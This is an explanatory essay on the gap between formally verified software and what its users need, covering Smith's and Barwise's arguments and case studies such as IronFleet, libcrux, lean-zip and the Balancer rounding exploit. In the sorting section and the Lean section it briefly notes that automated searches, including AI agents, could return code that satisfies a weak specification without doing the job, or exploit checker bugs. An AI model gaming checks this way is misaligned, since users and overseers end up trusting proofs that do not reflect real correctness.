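# Verified software that met its specification yet failed its users

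## What a proof of correctness does and does not say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system satisfies its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Usually a computer checks the proof. The founding papers date from the 1960s, and for about two decades the method worked only on small programs. It has since been used on compilers, operating systems, aircraft, an airport shuttle and a nuclear power station. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) examines more than thirty verified systems in use.

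A proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with its specification on every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought to test, whereas a test checks only some inputs. It does not show that the specification describes the right behavior. People easily take "proved correct" to mean "will do what I need", but some systems have failed the people who relied on them while every theorem about them remained true. Some researchers now propose to give AI systems safety guarantees of the same mathematical kind, so it matters exactly what such a guarantee covers.

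### The basic terms

A specification can describe everything about a program's behaviour that matters, or only a small part of it. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, gives an extreme example. A function named "inc" should add one to a number, but its specification requires only that it take an integer and return an integer, so a version that subtracts one is provably correct under that specification.

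Validation checks whether a specification describes what people want. It differs in kind from verification because one side of the comparison is in people's heads. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that a specification has no oracle (an independent source of right answers) other than the user. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) raised the same worry when they opened their attack on program verification with a challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to anyone who replaces a vague intuition with a precise definition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

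Certification is an authority's decision that a system meets a standard, as when an aviation regulator certifies an aircraft. The authority often relies on test results and evidence about how the developers worked, without a proof. Computer scientists sometimes use the word loosely. Huang and colleagues, for example, write of "certified" compilers when they mean proved ones. "Certified" and "proved" are best kept apart, because an authority's approval and a proof are different sorts of evidence.

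Every proof also relies on things it does not prove, which together are called its trusted computing base. (NIST, the American standards agency, gives the term a narrower security sense in its entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*: all the mechanisms that together enforce a security policy.) One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all other programs on a machine may do. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for one processor family, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts. The trusted computing base also includes the proof-checking program and the specification itself, since the proof has no higher standard to check the specification against.

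### Jackson and Zave's scheme

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how to distinguish a specification from the purpose it serves. Zave recalls in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better. They started from the idea that a machine's purpose lies outside the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a requirement as a condition on the environment.

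The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* sets out the scheme's three kinds of statement from the pair's 1997 paper. A requirement, R, describes the world as the customer would like the machine to make it. A domain assumption, D, describes the world as it is with or without the machine. A specification, S, also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) explains that a specification can refer only to events at the machine's boundary, which the machine can sense or cause, while requirements mostly concern things it cannot observe.

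Write P for the program and C for the computer that runs it, and read "⊢" as "together guarantee". Two things then have to hold:

P, C ⊢ S

S, D ⊢ R

Software engineering courses teach the second line as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula (see, for example, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, *A reference model for requirements engineering*, 2023). A proof of program correctness normally establishes only the first line.

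Easterbrook's example is a lock on a building, with the requirement that only authorised people get in. A computer can't detect whether someone is authorised, so the specification says to unlock the door when someone types a valid password. For this to satisfy the requirement, the designer has to assume that authorised people receive passwords, remember them and keep them secret. That may be true in an office, but Easterbrook suggests that in a care home for the elderly, residents who cannot remember their passwords will share them. The program still meets its specification, and a proof of that would still be valid, but the building is no longer secure because the designer's assumptions (D) are false.

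Now suppose D is true. The stated requirement, R, was to keep unauthorised people out, and a door that never opens meets it. But the owner also wanted staff to get in to work, and presumably wanted everyone to get out in a fire, and R mentions neither. The scheme therefore needs a fourth item, intent, which is what users and designers want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. R is somebody's attempt to express intent, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

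A valid proof that P satisfies S does not guarantee that P serves its users. S may be too weak to ensure R even when D holds, D may be false, or R may omit part of the intent. The intent–specification gap is the difference between what the formal specification requires and what people want. Lahiri's broader "intent gap" is the difference between what a user means and what a program does, so it also includes ordinary bugs. His example of how it arises is a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean keeping one copy of each number, giving [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every copy of any repeated number, giving [1, 3, 4].

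### A sorting function that returns nothing

Sorting offers a simple example of the gap between meeting a specification and serving users. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that for every input, the output is in ascending order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter in an online textbook on machine-checked proof, defines "in ascending order" with three rules: the empty list is sorted; any list with one element is sorted; and a list that starts with x and then y is sorted if x ≤ y and the part from y onwards is sorted.

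A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns [], which is sorted by the first rule. The same reasoning applies to every other input, which completes the proof, and a proof checker would be right to accept it. The specification is vacuous, which means that a program can satisfy it for a trivial reason. Its substantive requirement applies to neighbouring elements, and an empty list has none.

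The textbook's own specification fixes this with a second clause. A function f is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is sorted and f(l) is a permutation of l. A permutation has the same elements, each the same number of times, in any order. Without the requirement on counts, a function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still meet the specification, because every number in each list also appears in the other.

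With both clauses, returning an empty list satisfies the specification only when the input is empty. For plain numbers, the repaired specification fully determines the output, since any list of numbers has exactly one sorted permutation. This is about as good as a specification gets, but it still doesn't cover everything.

Running time is one property the specification leaves out. A function could satisfy both clauses by trying every possible ordering of the input until it found a sorted one. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings a second, the worst case takes some 77 years. Insertion sort, the method in the textbook chapter, meets the same specification with at most 190 comparisons for the same list. The chapter explicitly leaves time and memory out of its proofs.

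The specification also leaves open the order of equal items. This doesn't matter for bare numbers, since two copies of 3 are interchangeable, but people usually sort records. Suppose a list in alphabetical order holds Ana, aged 30, Ben, 25, and Carla, 30, and someone sorts it by age. Ben comes first, but the specification allows Ana and Carla to follow in either order, so the user may lose the alphabetical order within each age. Published specifications can have omissions like this. *VeriEquivBench* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, includes a problem from an earlier collection whose specification fails to require that elements keep their relative order from the input.

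Experts also miss specifications that an empty list can satisfy. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function to find the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, and it ruled out duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but returning an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in *A benchmark for vericoding*, for which they collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write code for them together with a proof. In a random sample of the specifications they had translated between languages, they found a handful with trivial solutions. Some of these came from faulty machine translation, and others from people leaving out requirements they had intended.

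Automation makes such slips more dangerous. A human programmer given the weak sorting specification would still write a function that sorts, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. An automated search for any code the checker will accept isn't guided by that purpose, so it could return a function that doesn't sort.

### Smith's argument

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a conference paper about nuclear war, is the classic statement of what proofs cannot do. It begins on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The officials who discussed the alarm did not believe it, because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon, which nobody who designed the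 system had anticipated.

Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, says a proof would not have helped.

The argument starts from the fact that computers work with models. To build a drug-dispensing system, a designer has to represent the patient somehow, perhaps as a body weight and an absorption rate. Every model ignores most of its subject, because otherwise nobody could reason with it. But when the system acts, the drug goes into a real patient, including everything the model left out.

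In Smith's account, a specification and a program are both written in terms of a model. The specification describes the desired behaviour, and the program gives instructions. A correctness proof shows that anything that follows the instructions fits the description, but it does not address the relation between the model and the world. Smith adds that no theory of that relation exists, and proposes that computer scientists drop the word "correctness" and speak of "relative consistency" between two formal objects.

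At Thule, the program worked correctly according to its model, but the model was too simple because it left out the moon. A specification written by the same designers would have left out the moon too, and a proof that the program met it would have succeeded. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the designers relied on a false domain assumption (D), roughly that echoes of that strength come from missiles.

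Smith's second argument is that specifications omit requirements people take for granted. Suppose a program is meant to factor a number C, and its specification requires it to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program proved to meet this specification may answer 1 and 14. If the specification also forbids the number 1, the program may answer −1 and −14. (For a prime such as 13, the amended specification leaves −1 and −13 as the only whole-number answer.) Specifications for physical products have the same gaps. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that states the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. It would not occur to anyone to add that the refrigerator must not weigh over a ton or fling projectiles when the door opens. A proof checker does not add the requirements that human readers of a contract supply from common sense.

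### How far the argument reaches

One objection to Smith's conclusion is that if a theorem about a model establishes nothing reliable about the world, then bridge-building and astronomy are open to the same doubt as program verification. The logician Jon Barwise made this case in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He agrees that a proof concerns a mathematical model and that mathematics cannot prove the model faithful, but argues that all applied mathematics works this way. People come to trust a model through experience and through knowledge of how the modelled thing works. By this standard, models of computers do rather well, because people designed the machines and understand them.

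Later evidence supports Barwise on this point. The developers of seL4 report no functional-correctness defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the functional-correctness proof in 2009, but they did find defects in every class of code that the proof left out. One would expect this pattern if the formal model of the machine is good and the proof is effective at excluding defects. The developers also warn that users may expect things of the kernel that none of the proved properties capture.

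Barwise, though, was defending only proofs of program correctness, which means that a program carries out a given algorithm. He distinguishes this from the correctness of a whole computer system, which means that the machine accomplishes the intended task in the world. He agrees with Smith that the second also needs a model of the surroundings and the users. Many so-called bugs, he writes, are failures to anticipate some situation or use, and compared with modelling users, modelling a computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake". Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, went further in a column that egdaylight quotes, writing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

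Ladkin (1996) attacks Smith more directly in *Limiting Program Verification*, arguing that if people could reach the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. They evidently can, so they must have some direct access to the facts, and they can in principle write a specification about those facts. A description can also leave things out and still be true. "My jacket is red" can be true without mentioning the buttons. Ladkin concludes that some systems can provably meet their requirements, hardware faults aside.

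This holds as a point of logic, but it applies to few systems. Ladkin's examples are mathematical calculations and some "boring systems" whose specifications contain only safety properties, which define what must never happen. He concedes that the argument does not cover the drug dispenser or the early-warning system, and he calls requirements the logical weak point. Even a mathematical program can have the wrong specification. Smith's factoring program deals only with numbers, so the question of how the model relates to the world hardly arises, but its specification still did not capture what its author wanted.

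Smith's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws, though still a serious one. A proof can give very strong grounds for believing that a machine will do what its specification requires, but evidence that the specification is the right one has to come from outside the proof.

### What counts as a case

A verified system can fail because of a fault in code that nobody verified, rather than in its specification. A case shows an intent–specification gap only if there is a record of what someone proved or an authority certified, the system conformed to it at the time of the failure, and there is evidence of what users expected instead.

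The Thule alarm does not qualify, because Smith could not point to a specification that anyone had proved or certified the system against. It only shows how a gap could arise. The condition about expectations also needs care. Smith asks whose intent counts: that of the technician who was told to distinguish two volts from four, that of the President, or the one that history will say everybody should have had. In hindsight, any disappointment can be described as a broken expectation, so the best evidence is what people wrote, assumed or relied on before the failure.

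The gaps come in four kinds. The specification may lack a property that users needed, as with the empty list. It may depend on a false domain assumption, as with the shared passwords. The formal model may omit something the real machine does. For example, seL4's proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing. Finally, a certificate may cover less than the people who rely on it think.

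A failure can fit more than one of these descriptions. Computer Things gives the example of the old informal proofs of binary search, a standard way to look something up in a sorted list. The proofs treated integers as unlimited in size, but many programming languages use machine integers, which overflow when a sum grows too large. The proofs can be described as establishing the wrong property, or as establishing the right one on a false assumption.

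## Where verified systems fail: unproved parts, faulty tools, weak specifications

Most of the faults people have found in verified systems are ordinary bugs, either in code that nobody proved or in the tools that check the proofs. To a user, these bugs can look just like a gap in the specification. Developers can deal with them by proving or testing more of the system, but more proof rarely helps when the specification itself describes the wrong behavior.

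### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the most useful count. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even when messages are lost and machines crash. The study examined three research prototypes. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers, using the standard protocols Multi-Paxos and Raft respectively. Chapar stores data and guarantees causal consistency, meaning that anyone who can see a change can also see the earlier changes it depends on. All three came with machine-checked proofs that their code implements their protocols correctly.

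The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and testing. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications. They looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none.

Most of the shim-layer bugs were mundane. Verdi's servers regularly saved a snapshot of their state but erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Verdi also relied on a single operating system call to return a client's whole request, and it failed when only part had arrived. Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

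Some of the eleven are harder to classify. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice, but their algorithm assumes a reliable network. When a packet arrived twice, a server could apply an old update on top of a newer one. The developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as communication works the way their model requires. That is true, so the bug is as much a false domain assumption as a coding error. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The proof did not cover memory use, so this bug could equally be classed as a gap in the specification, like the sorting specification's omission of running time.

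Two of the three tool bugs together made the build tool report success for every program, including one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's package included a prover (the program that searches for proofs) with incompatible libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool read the verifier's line about the number of errors, which was zero, and stopped before the line that reported the crash. The third bug made the tool report that it had found no errors if a user interrupted verification. The core parts of the verifiers, which do the reasoning, caused none of these failures.

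For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from a single year for four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. The researchers warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But they offer a plausible explanation for finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is that a verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the checker has a matching mistake that hides it.

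### Seven changed lines in IronFleet

The simpler of the two specification bugs is in an example program that came with Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and a second user who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program should have checked that the photo was there, but it checked only that the post was not empty. It made this check at a point it could reach only if the post read "Uploaded", so the check could never fail, which makes it a vacuous specification.

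The IronFleet bug concerns duplicate requests. Suppose a client sends a request to add one to a replicated counter, and the reply gets lost. The client sends the request again because the servers may not have acted on the first copy. If they act on both copies, the counter goes up by two. Libraries like IronFleet usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring any number they have already handled. Programmers call the result "exactly-once" behaviour.

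IronFleet's code removed duplicates. Its developers had set out to prove linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like one machine handling one request at a time. To test whether the proof also covered duplicate removal, the researchers disabled the removal by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed the verifier.

They then confirmed the problem from the specification alone, which allowed the servers to carry out the same request any number of times. They combined it with the specification of IronFleet's own counter application and proved, with a machine-checked lemma, that a single "add one" could leave the counter at any value.

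The developers agreed about the facts but did not accept that this was a bug. As they understood it, linearizability doesn't include exactly-once behaviour, and the application using the library could remove duplicates itself. They said they had known that the specification did not cover exactly-once behaviour, and they added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, because applications generally expect such a library to handle each request once and would compute wrong results if it didn't. They also admit that they did not notice at first that the guarantee was missing.

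This is a real gap in the specification even though, as the developers replied, they had never promised the property. Programmers using the library would have expected it. The gap did no harm, because the code did more than the specification required. But a future change could accidentally break the removal of duplicates, and the verifier would not report an error.

### The dispute over libcrux

No business relied on IronFleet, but people do depend on libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs.

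Only one of the nine bugs had a recorded effect on users. On some machines, libcrux handled byte order incorrectly, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, in a part of its encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Another bug was a message counter that could overflow and return to zero, making the encryption reuse numbers it must never use twice. Both were ordinary bugs in code that no proof covered.

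Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged bugs in a fallback routine and in an unverified wrapper, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He added that libcrux was still a pre-release library, that its documentation recorded which parts had proofs, and that users should expect bugs in the rest. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, complained that he had left out the most serious findings, including the counter. It then published *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which reported three more errors, these in the specifications and proofs.

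The first can be checked by hand. ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, compresses whole numbers from 0 to 3328 into d bits and later expands them again. To expand a compressed number x, the standard says to compute 3329x / 2ᵈ and round to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division on a computer always rounds down, so a programmer gets the nearest whole number by first adding half the divisor:

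⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The 1664 belongs in the compression formula, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives ⌊1664 / 2⌋ = 832, but the correct answer is 0. The specification and the standard both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0, so Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly when it writes that they disagree on every input for the values of d it lists.

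The second error was in the specification of encryption, which added two polynomials in different mathematical representations without first converting one of them. Both errors were in the specification, and the code that runs was correct. Nobody noticed because the build settings made the checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them.

The third error was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, fit into a single bit. The build skipped this module's proofs by default because they were slow, but the project's status page listed the module as fully verified. The fourth error came a few days later, in a digital signature library. According to Symbolic Software (2026), the formal description of an Intel processor operation was wrong, which made some of the axioms behind the proofs false.

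None of the four cases shows a system that met its specification and failed its users. In the first two, the specification was wrong and the code was correct to depart from it. Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. It seems more likely that the proofs could not have been finished, because the code computes something else, and that trying to finish them would have exposed the mistake. Nobody ran the proof of the false lemma, and the false axioms were a fault in the trusted computing base.

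Both sides have a commercial interest, and Symbolic Software offers cryptographic audits. Bhargavan's statement is defensible if a bug in verified code means that the running program computes the wrong result. It would still have misled a customer who read on the status page that a module had a complete correctness proof. If there is an intent–specification gap, it is that the certificate covers less than people think.

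### lean-zip and the Lean proof checker

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a tool for checking proofs, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte: compressing the data and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how its writer had another AI agent attack lean-zip, mainly by fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks it). The writer first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found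 two faults elsewhere.

One fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + n bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program then tried to read far more data into that space than it could hold. A malformed 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It used the size given in a file's header without checking it against the real file, so a tiny file whose header listed a size in exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

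The first fault was in the trusted computing base. The second was an ordinary bug in the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about, although the blog describes it as a missing specification. Anyone who had heard that lean-zip was verified from end to end might reasonably have expected the proofs to cover the archive reader.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy it, and it doesn't cover data the compressor never produced, which is what an attacker would send. lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format, and Lean's type system rules out many memory errors, so this weakness caused none of the faults the agent found.

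In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported a flaw in Lean itself, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can work out what a function returns by reasoning from its logical definition or by compiling and running it, and a feature named native_decide lets a proof use the compiled result. For one function that extracts part of a string, the two methods disagreed when the starting position was extremely large. The logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole original string. Someone could therefore "prove" that the same string was both empty and not empty, and use that contradiction to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

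Lean accepted a theorem without a valid proof, which is a fault in the tool rather than in a specification. The damage was limited because Lean lists the use of compiled code as an extra axiom when someone asks what a proof depends on. The Lean team fixed the memory-safety problem within about three hours and the rest within five days.

The flaw also did not affect Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. A soundness bug there is more serious because it can let a false statement through. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes such bugs as rare but real, and AI tools have since made them easier to find. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a bug fixed in July let a malicious program get any theorem past the kernel, even under the procedure Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker did not share the bug, but Ramana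 Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a proof could exploit it together with a separate bug in that checker. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released in September, fixed three kernel soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had found. Honest authors are unlikely to trigger such bugs by accident, but an automated search for anything the checker will accept might find them.

### The record of success

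Huang and colleagues' survey of deployed verified systems started with 65 candidates and kept 32, of which 21 were still in use or under development. One of them, iFACTS, helps British air-traffic controllers predict where aircraft will be up to 18 minutes ahead. Its developers proved that it is free of run-time errors such as division by zero, and it has been in full operation since 2011.

The best evidence that proofs prevent bugs comes from compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. CompCert is a verified compiler for C. Huang and colleagues report that the testing tool Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two leading unverified compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert after six years of processor time. A second tool found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM and none in CompCert. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! notes that Csmith did find bugs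 in CompCert's unverified front end.

Most of the failures in the survey arose in parts of the system that the proofs did not cover. CoCon, for example, manages the papers and reviews of academic conferences, and its developers proved that it keeps confidential information from people who should not see it. The second time a conference used it, a bug in the unverified web interface made privacy violations possible. Twenty-two of the project teams surveyed said they depended on unverified elements.

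Specification errors appear in the survey too, though less often. Manual inspection found three in Ironclad Apps, a set of verified network applications. The team behind the driverless shuttle at the Paris airport found mistakes in their formal version of the written requirements. HACL* is an older cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan, who worked on it, says that in nine years the project twice found bugs in its specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the unverified connecting code.

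### Why collected failures do not give a failure rate

Specification errors are a minority in both detailed counts. They make up 2 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems and 3 of Kobeissi's 13, excluding the false lemma. These fractions cover only the bugs that particular people found in particular systems, so they don't measure how likely a verified system is to fail its users.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of systems or by the hours they have been running. Nobody knows either of those totals for verified systems. Huang and colleagues tried to list the verified systems in use, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some whose owners never published anything. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) presents the same difficulty. It studies bounded model checking, which checks a program's behaviour exhaustively but only up to a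 fixed limit, and it found specification errors in 35 harnesses (the small programs that set up such checks) across ten open-source projects. Working programmers therefore do make such errors, but the count of 35 alone isn't enough to calculate how often.

Collections of failures are also biased, because people choose the cases for having failed. The survey has the opposite bias, since teams usually publish papers about projects that succeeded. Huang and colleagues admit this and add that they had trouble finding out whether later updates to the systems had been verified.

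A sample of three systems is also too small to show that protocol bugs are rare. Suppose the three distributed systems were a random sample of all verified ones, and the researchers would have noticed any protocol bug. If a fraction p of all such systems had a protocol bug, the chance of finding none in three would be (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. The count alone is therefore compatible with protocol bugs in more than half of all verified distributed systems. The argument that they are rarer depends on how proofs work and on results like CompCert's.

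Specification errors are also harder to notice than bugs that crash a server, because a program that meets a weak specification passes both the proof and any test based on that specification. The researchers found the gap in IronFleet only because they compared its specification with what applications expect. The true share of specification errors could therefore be higher than the counts. The counts also depend on who classifies the bugs, since IronFleet's developers would not have counted this gap.

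That share may well grow as AI makes it easier to find and fix the other kinds of bug. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified programs to check the output of solvers, the automated reasoning tools on which many proofs depend. It concludes that once code, proofs and solvers have all passed such checks, correctness depends on the specifications, which the agents also write.

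## Proofs of a property that was not enough: Balancer and Wi-Fi

IronFleet's specification let servers carry out the same request many times, but this harmed nobody because the code removed duplicates. The Balancer exchange and WPA2, for years the usual protection on Wi-Fi networks, did fail their users. Specialists had proved useful properties of both systems, and those properties still held, but they did not cover the ways the systems failed.

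### What Certora proved about Balancer

Balancer is a currency exchange that runs as a set of programs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. Depositors put two or more digital currencies, called tokens, into a pool, and traders swap one token for another against it. Depositors receive shares in return, each representing a proportional part of the pool's holdings. To set prices, the pool computes a number D, its "invariant", from its balances and charges each trader whatever keeps D constant, plus a fee.

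Certora, a firm that sells formal verification, examined the pools of the exchange's second version, Balancer v2, between June and September 2022. According to Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022), its prover showed that the code was correct with respect to formal rules that the Balancer and Certora teams had written. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) later described two properties it had proved:

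- The sum of all users' share balances never exceeds the total supply of shares.
- Nobody can mint (create) new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's total assets.

These properties are sensible to prove for an exchange because they rule out counterfeit shares, but neither covers what a trader pays in a swap.

### How rounding emptied the pools

Balancer's programs compute with whole numbers, so they have to round. The usual rule, as Certora explains, is to round in the pool's favour, but one function in Balancer v2 did the opposite. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the pool converted that amount at the token's exchange rate, rounded the result down, and charged for the smaller amount.

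Suppose a pool holds 100 units of token A and 100 of token B, one A is worth 1.1 B, and the pool has issued 100 shares. (The example ignores fees and the way a real pool's prices shift as its balances change.) A trader asks for 9 A, which are worth 9 × 1.1 = 9.9 B. The pool should round up and charge 10 B, but it rounds down and charges 9. After ten such purchases, the trader has paid 90 B for 90 A. Selling all 90 A at once brings in 90 × 1.1 = 99 B, which needs no rounding, so the trader gains 9 B.

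Nobody created or redeemed a share, so both proved properties hold. But the value of the pool's tokens fell from 110 + 100 = 210 B to 110 + 91 = 201 B. Each share therefore fell from 2.10 B to 2.01 B, and the depositors paid for the trader's profit.

This hardly matters in trades of normal size, because each conversion loses less than one unit however large the amount. A purchase of 9,000,009 A should cost 9,900,009.9 B, and rounding down loses the same 0.9 B, or one part in 11 million. Many tokens on Balancer divide into 10¹⁸ units, so the loss is an even smaller share of a purchase of one whole token. The attackers had to make the balances tiny to profit from the error.

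Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, explain how the attack worked. The attackers mainly targeted Composable Stable Pools, where traders could swap the pool's own shares as well as its other tokens. Balancer also let a trader submit a batch of swaps and settle the net debt at the end. The attackers could therefore borrow shares, exchange them for nearly everything in the pool, and trade against what was left. The critical swap often took 17 units out of a balance of 18. At an exchange rate of about 1.058, those 17 units were worth 17.99, but the pool counted them as 17, as if the exchange rate were 1.

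CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* follows one raid in detail. The pool held ordinary ether and a form of staked ether (ether that its owner has locked up to earn a return), each unit of which was worth about 1.218 units of ordinary ether. The attackers first swapped 6,826 borrowed shares for 4,271 staked and 1,977 ordinary ether. This left 100 billion of the smallest units of each, or one ten-millionth of a coin. They then repeated a cycle of three swaps. The first reduced the staked balance to 5 of these smallest units. In the second, they bought 4 of those 5, which were worth 4.87 units of ordinary ether but counted by the pool as 4. The third put some staked ether back so the cycle could start again.

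After 25 cycles, D was much smaller than it should have been. The pool used D to price its shares, so the shares had become very cheap. The attackers bought 6,846 shares, enough to repay those they had borrowed, for about 11 staked and 13 ordinary ether. They kept about 4,260 staked and 1,964 ordinary ether.

The second proved property presumably requires only that assets increase, since Certora later listed a rule about share value among the things it had not proved. The property calls for a "corresponding" increase, which a quick reader might take to mean that it also sets the price of a share.

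### The two missing properties

Three days after the attack, Certora published two more properties that it said would have caught the error. One is that swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the original amount. The other is that no user operation lowers the value of a share. The trader in the example violates both by turning 90 B into 99 B and taking 9 cents' worth of B out of every share.

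Each property fits into a single sentence, and Certora says that it routinely proves properties of this kind for other exchanges and lending services, so the omission looks like a simple oversight. But writing down the right property might not have been enough. To make the proofs manageable, Certora had replaced some of the pool's mathematical functions with simpler ones, and it concedes that this "can also mask small, compounding rounding discrepancies". If the simplified functions did not round as the real ones did, the prover might have accepted the round-trip property for the simplified pool even though the real pool violated it.

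The case otherwise meets the conditions for an intent–specification gap. Certora's review corresponds to version 5 of the Composable Stable Pool, and SecurityWeek reports that the attack mainly affected version 5 pools. Nobody has shown that the attackers broke either of the proved properties, though the proofs simplified the arithmetic and so did not cover the exact code that ran.

A comment written beside the faulty function before the attack also shows what the programmers wanted. In it, they acknowledged that correct rounding would not always go in the same direction, but explained that the function rounded everything down because "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". Brener and colleagues found that in an earlier version of the comment, the programmers had written that there would be no rounding error unless other code redefined the scaling factor. In 2021, Balancer's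 developers added pools that redefined the factor to include exchange rates.

Security reviewers had seen the problem too. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* says that the firm reported the same vulnerability in October 2021, in a different type of Balancer pool, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it. It marked the finding "undetermined severity". When it reviewed the Composable Stable Pools in September 2022, the mathematics library was out of scope. OpenZeppelin's audits had covered only pools without the exchange rates, and Certora had simplified the mathematics. Three competent firms had therefore looked at Balancer v2, each with some of the relevant arithmetic out of view. (All three have reputations to protect, but their accounts of the error agree.)

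### How much the attackers took

Published figures for the loss range from $75 million to $130 million, mostly because they don't all include the same losses. On the day of the attack, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quoted an early estimate of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. CertiK's total of about $130 million consists of $113 million from Balancer itself, $12.4 million from Bex and $3.8 million from Beets. Bex and Beets are exchanges built on copies of Balancer's code. Brener and colleagues also include the copies in their figure of more than $120 million.

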